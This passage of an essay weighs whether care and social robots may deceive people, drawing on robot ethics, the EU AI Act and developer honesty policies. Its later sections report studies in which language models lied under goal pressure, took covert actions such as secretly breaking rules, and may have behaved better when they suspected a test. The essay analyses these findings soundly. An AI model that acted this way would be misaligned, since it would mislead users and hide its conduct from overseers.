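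The choice of ethical framework can determine in advance whether a robot may deceive, since a strict Kantian set of rules would always require honesty. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) planned for the robot to use moral emotions, such as a calculated level of empathy for the learner, to choose between conflicting frameworks. The version Chen and colleagues describe does not yet do this, and they list moral emotions as an extension.

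The same three researchers, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner, later questioned the wider project in *A Metaethical Reflection*, because people disagree about which ethical theory is right, social norms change, and a robot may behave differently outside the laboratory. They think programming robots to follow formal laws or codes is arguably justifiable, but see too many problems for now in deploying a robot that tries to reason about ethics like a human. That position favours a governor, which needs people to write its rules, over a robot that weighs moral theories.

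### Whether robots should deceive people at all

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey are among the best-known critics of deception in social robots, but in *We need to talk about deception in social robots!* (2020) they do not call for the strictest rule, a ban on every false impression. They argue that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whoever benefits from it. They start from the person deceived, and argue that a robot can cause false beliefs even if nobody intended it to. Its looks and behaviour can make people overestimate its abilities or believe that it has feelings. People may then trust it too much, or leave it to care for children and frail older adults.

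A governor inspects the messages that a robot is about to send, so it would miss much of the deception caused by human likeness. A friendly face can mislead somebody before the robot has chosen any message. This kind of deception has to be addressed at the design stage. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) offers a draft framework for doing so. It distinguishes four levels of misleading human likeness according to how humanlike a system seems and how much agency and selfhood it appears to have. Under this framework, designers should ask whether the level they choose is necessary for the system's function, socially appropriate and ethically permissible.

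Others deny that a robot's show of feeling is deceptive at all. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher applies a theory he calls ethical behaviourism to such displays, which he categorises as superficial state deception. Under this theory, outward behaviour is what entitles us to attribute feelings to anyone, so a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares has not misrepresented itself. The sociologist Sherry Turkle disagrees. In a passage Danaher quotes, she writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling", so she considers a relationship built on such signals an illusion.

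Danaher's standard requires consistent behaviour, so a robot that shows concern only until its owner stops paying for a subscription would fail both his standard and Turkle's. His defence therefore covers fewer commercial products than it may seem to, but it still covers a robot that behaves the same way for as long as it works.

Danaher objects much more strongly to hidden state deception. His example, taken from other researchers, is a robot that turns its eyes away from somebody while a concealed camera keeps recording. He regards this as a form of betrayal and argues that it calls for special protections. He is less interested in lies about the outside world, such as a false report about a pill, because he thinks they raise few new philosophical problems. A designer still needs a rule for such lies, since almost every deception that Wagner and Arkin's program could choose is of this kind.

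In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), the philosopher Andreas Matthias examines robots that leave users with a false idea of what the machine can do. He considers such a deception permissible, and sometimes morally called for, if it meets four conditions based on the user's trust and autonomy and on the damage that deception does to communication.

Two deceptions with the same benefit score can affect the man's autonomy differently. False encouragement may help him learn to manage his own medicine and become more independent. A false message that leads him to accept a treatment he has refused might be just as good for his health, but it takes a decision away from him. The false encouragement still puts his autonomy at risk if he relies on a mistaken idea of his skill.

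Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* also allows a care robot to deceive in very restricted situations. It places the right answer between Kant and the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, but closer to Kant. It begins with the rule to do good and minimise harm.

### Judging the motive behind a deception

In *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue that a social robot must be able to recognise deception, or malicious people will manipulate it. They also want it to be able to use deceptive speech, because people rely on tact and white lies to get along. In one of their examples, a friend asks what you think of a poem, and you avoid the question by replying, perhaps truthfully, that it must have taken a lot of work.

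In their account, a speaker deceives by violating the shared norms of conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, in the service of an ulterior motive, a goal that takes priority over those norms. Someone who distracts a listener with an irrelevant truth is therefore deceiving. The definition is wider than Bond and Robinson's in this respect, and it does not require a benefit to the speaker.

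Danaher describes Isaac and Bridewell as accepting deception whenever it serves a greater good, but they argue more specifically that we should judge the ulterior motive rather than the truth of the words. The difference matters because a well-meant lie can turn out badly. If a man puts a pill in the wrong place and a robot praises him to spare his feelings, its motive is kind, but he may still take the wrong dose. A robot therefore needs a rule about foreseeable harm as well as one about motives.

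Danaher points out that the goals behind a robot's deception can often be traced to its designers or manufacturer. For example, a care robot might have the goal "keep the user practising", which sounds benevolent, but the company might have set that goal to sell more hours of use. Engineers can inspect a goal written into the software more easily than a person's motives, but they would also have to examine the company's reasons for setting it.

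Judging motives can distinguish the two hiding robots, which the matrix cannot do. Both immediately aim to avoid being found, but one hides to keep military equipment from attackers and the other to help burglars escape. A governor could use this distinction only if its designer had recorded the wider purpose of each task, and the burglars would have no reason to record theirs honestly.

### What European law prohibits

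Lawmakers have already written one rule about deception by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the sale and use of an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
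- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes most of the lies discussed so far. If the care robot praises a wrong answer in a memory game, the man may keep playing when he would otherwise have stopped, but he is unlikely to suffer significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) would not prohibit the deception. But if the robot praises him for a badly sorted pill box, and he relies on the praise and takes a double dose of heart medicine, all four conditions could be met. The manufacturer's wish to encourage him would not be a complete defence, because the effect of a technique counts as well as its aim.

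Harm can be psychological or financial as well as physical, according to the Act's preamble. A companion robot that falsely claims it will suffer if its owner cancels an expensive contract could therefore fall under the ban, depending on how much the owner loses.

The preamble says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards, for example by having the patient's explicit consent. This could protect the rehabilitation machine that understates patients' effort, if its use meets those standards. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the robot at the besieged base.

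A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a permission check would need more rules than this article. A robot that followed only the article could lie whenever nobody was likely to suffer significant harm, whether or not the person had agreed.

### When no module makes the decision

The hide-and-seek program stores the robot's location and the corridor each signal points to, so it can identify which of its signals are false. A robot that speaks through a large language model may have no such record. The model generates true and false sentences by the same process, from its instructions and the conversation so far. It has no separate module for choosing when to deceive, so a permission check can examine only the finished sentence or any reasoning the model writes before it.

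Developers therefore try to build the rule into the model through training, and some publish the behaviour they want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how Claude should behave. It makes honesty close to an absolute constraint, and says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It explicitly rules out white lies and true statements chosen to create a false impression. Claude may decline to share something, and may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as it does not mislead.

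The constitution applies these standards to sincere assertions. Role-play that the user has set up and persuasive essays that the user requests do not count as lying. A company can give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, also sets a default rule against lying. In the 2025 versions, the rule covers false statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It allows conventional answers to small talk such as "How are you?". Users can waive the rule, for instance by asking the model to pretend to be human, but a company that builds a product on the model cannot waive it for them. Another section tells models not to flatter people.

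The two documents mostly agree about the pill-sorting robot. Neither would let the manufacturer order false praise when the man misplaces a pill. If the man himself asks the robot to play an endlessly cheerful coach, both could allow it as long as he knows it is a performance. It is unclear what should happen if he agrees to false encouragement in general and then cannot tell which praise is sincere. The Model Spec's waiver seems to fit this case better than Anthropic's exception for role-play, because he would be relying on some of the praise as a real assessment.

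The documents differ more sharply from Isaac and Bridewell. Anthropic's constitution forbids even well-meant white lies, so a robot that followed it would have to find something true to say about the poem. The constitution also makes no general exception for opponents, so a robot that followed it strictly could refuse to tell the soldier where it was hiding but could not send him down the wrong corridor. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models may not fully fit it, so the document does not show how a military system would behave.

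### Whether models keep to honesty under pressure

Written rules help only if models follow them when a lie would serve their assigned goal. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, gave language models goals that conflicted with honesty, such as selling a product with a known flaw, and had them talk with simulated people over several turns. Every model was truthful less than half the time. Instructions could make the models more truthful or more deceptive, but even models told to be truthful sometimes lied.

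Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguished models' lies from their mistakes in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first asked a model about a fact in neutral terms, to find out what it appeared to believe. They then pressured it to say something else, for instance by telling it to defend a company. A statement counted as a lie only if it contradicted the model's earlier answer. Many leading models lied often under this pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so installing a more capable model would not necessarily make a robot more honest.

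In both studies, the models' instructions gave them a reason to lie. The results are therefore less informative about unprompted deception, but highly relevant to a robot whose manufacturer supplies its goals. An instruction to keep a learner motivated no matter what creates similar pressure without mentioning lies.

Training on explicit rules can reduce deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to respond only after recalling and reasoning about written principles against covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly breaking rules. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

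Part of this improvement may come from models recognising that they were being tested. The trained models mentioned this possibility more often, and the researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher. Even at 0.4 per cent, a care robot that gave feedback 50 times a day would deceive someone about once every five days, if the rate applied to each piece of feedback.

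Studies of robots are scarcer and usually address a different question. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave language models descriptions of possible robot tasks. The models accepted some dangerous or unlawful ones, including misstatements that could cause accidents and taking away people's mobility aids. This shows that a model may fail to refuse a harmful deception when somebody orders it, but not how often a robot would choose one to reach its own goal. The researchers tested only the models' answers, and no physical robot acted on them in front of a person.

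A designer who doesn't want to rely on training alone could still add a governor, a separate program that checks some of the language model's statements against the robot's own evidence. If the model generates a sentence claiming that every pill is in the right place, the governor could compare it with the camera's record of the pill box and block it if the two disagree. This check would catch the false praise most likely to hurt someone, but a camera can't show whether "you're doing really well" is true.
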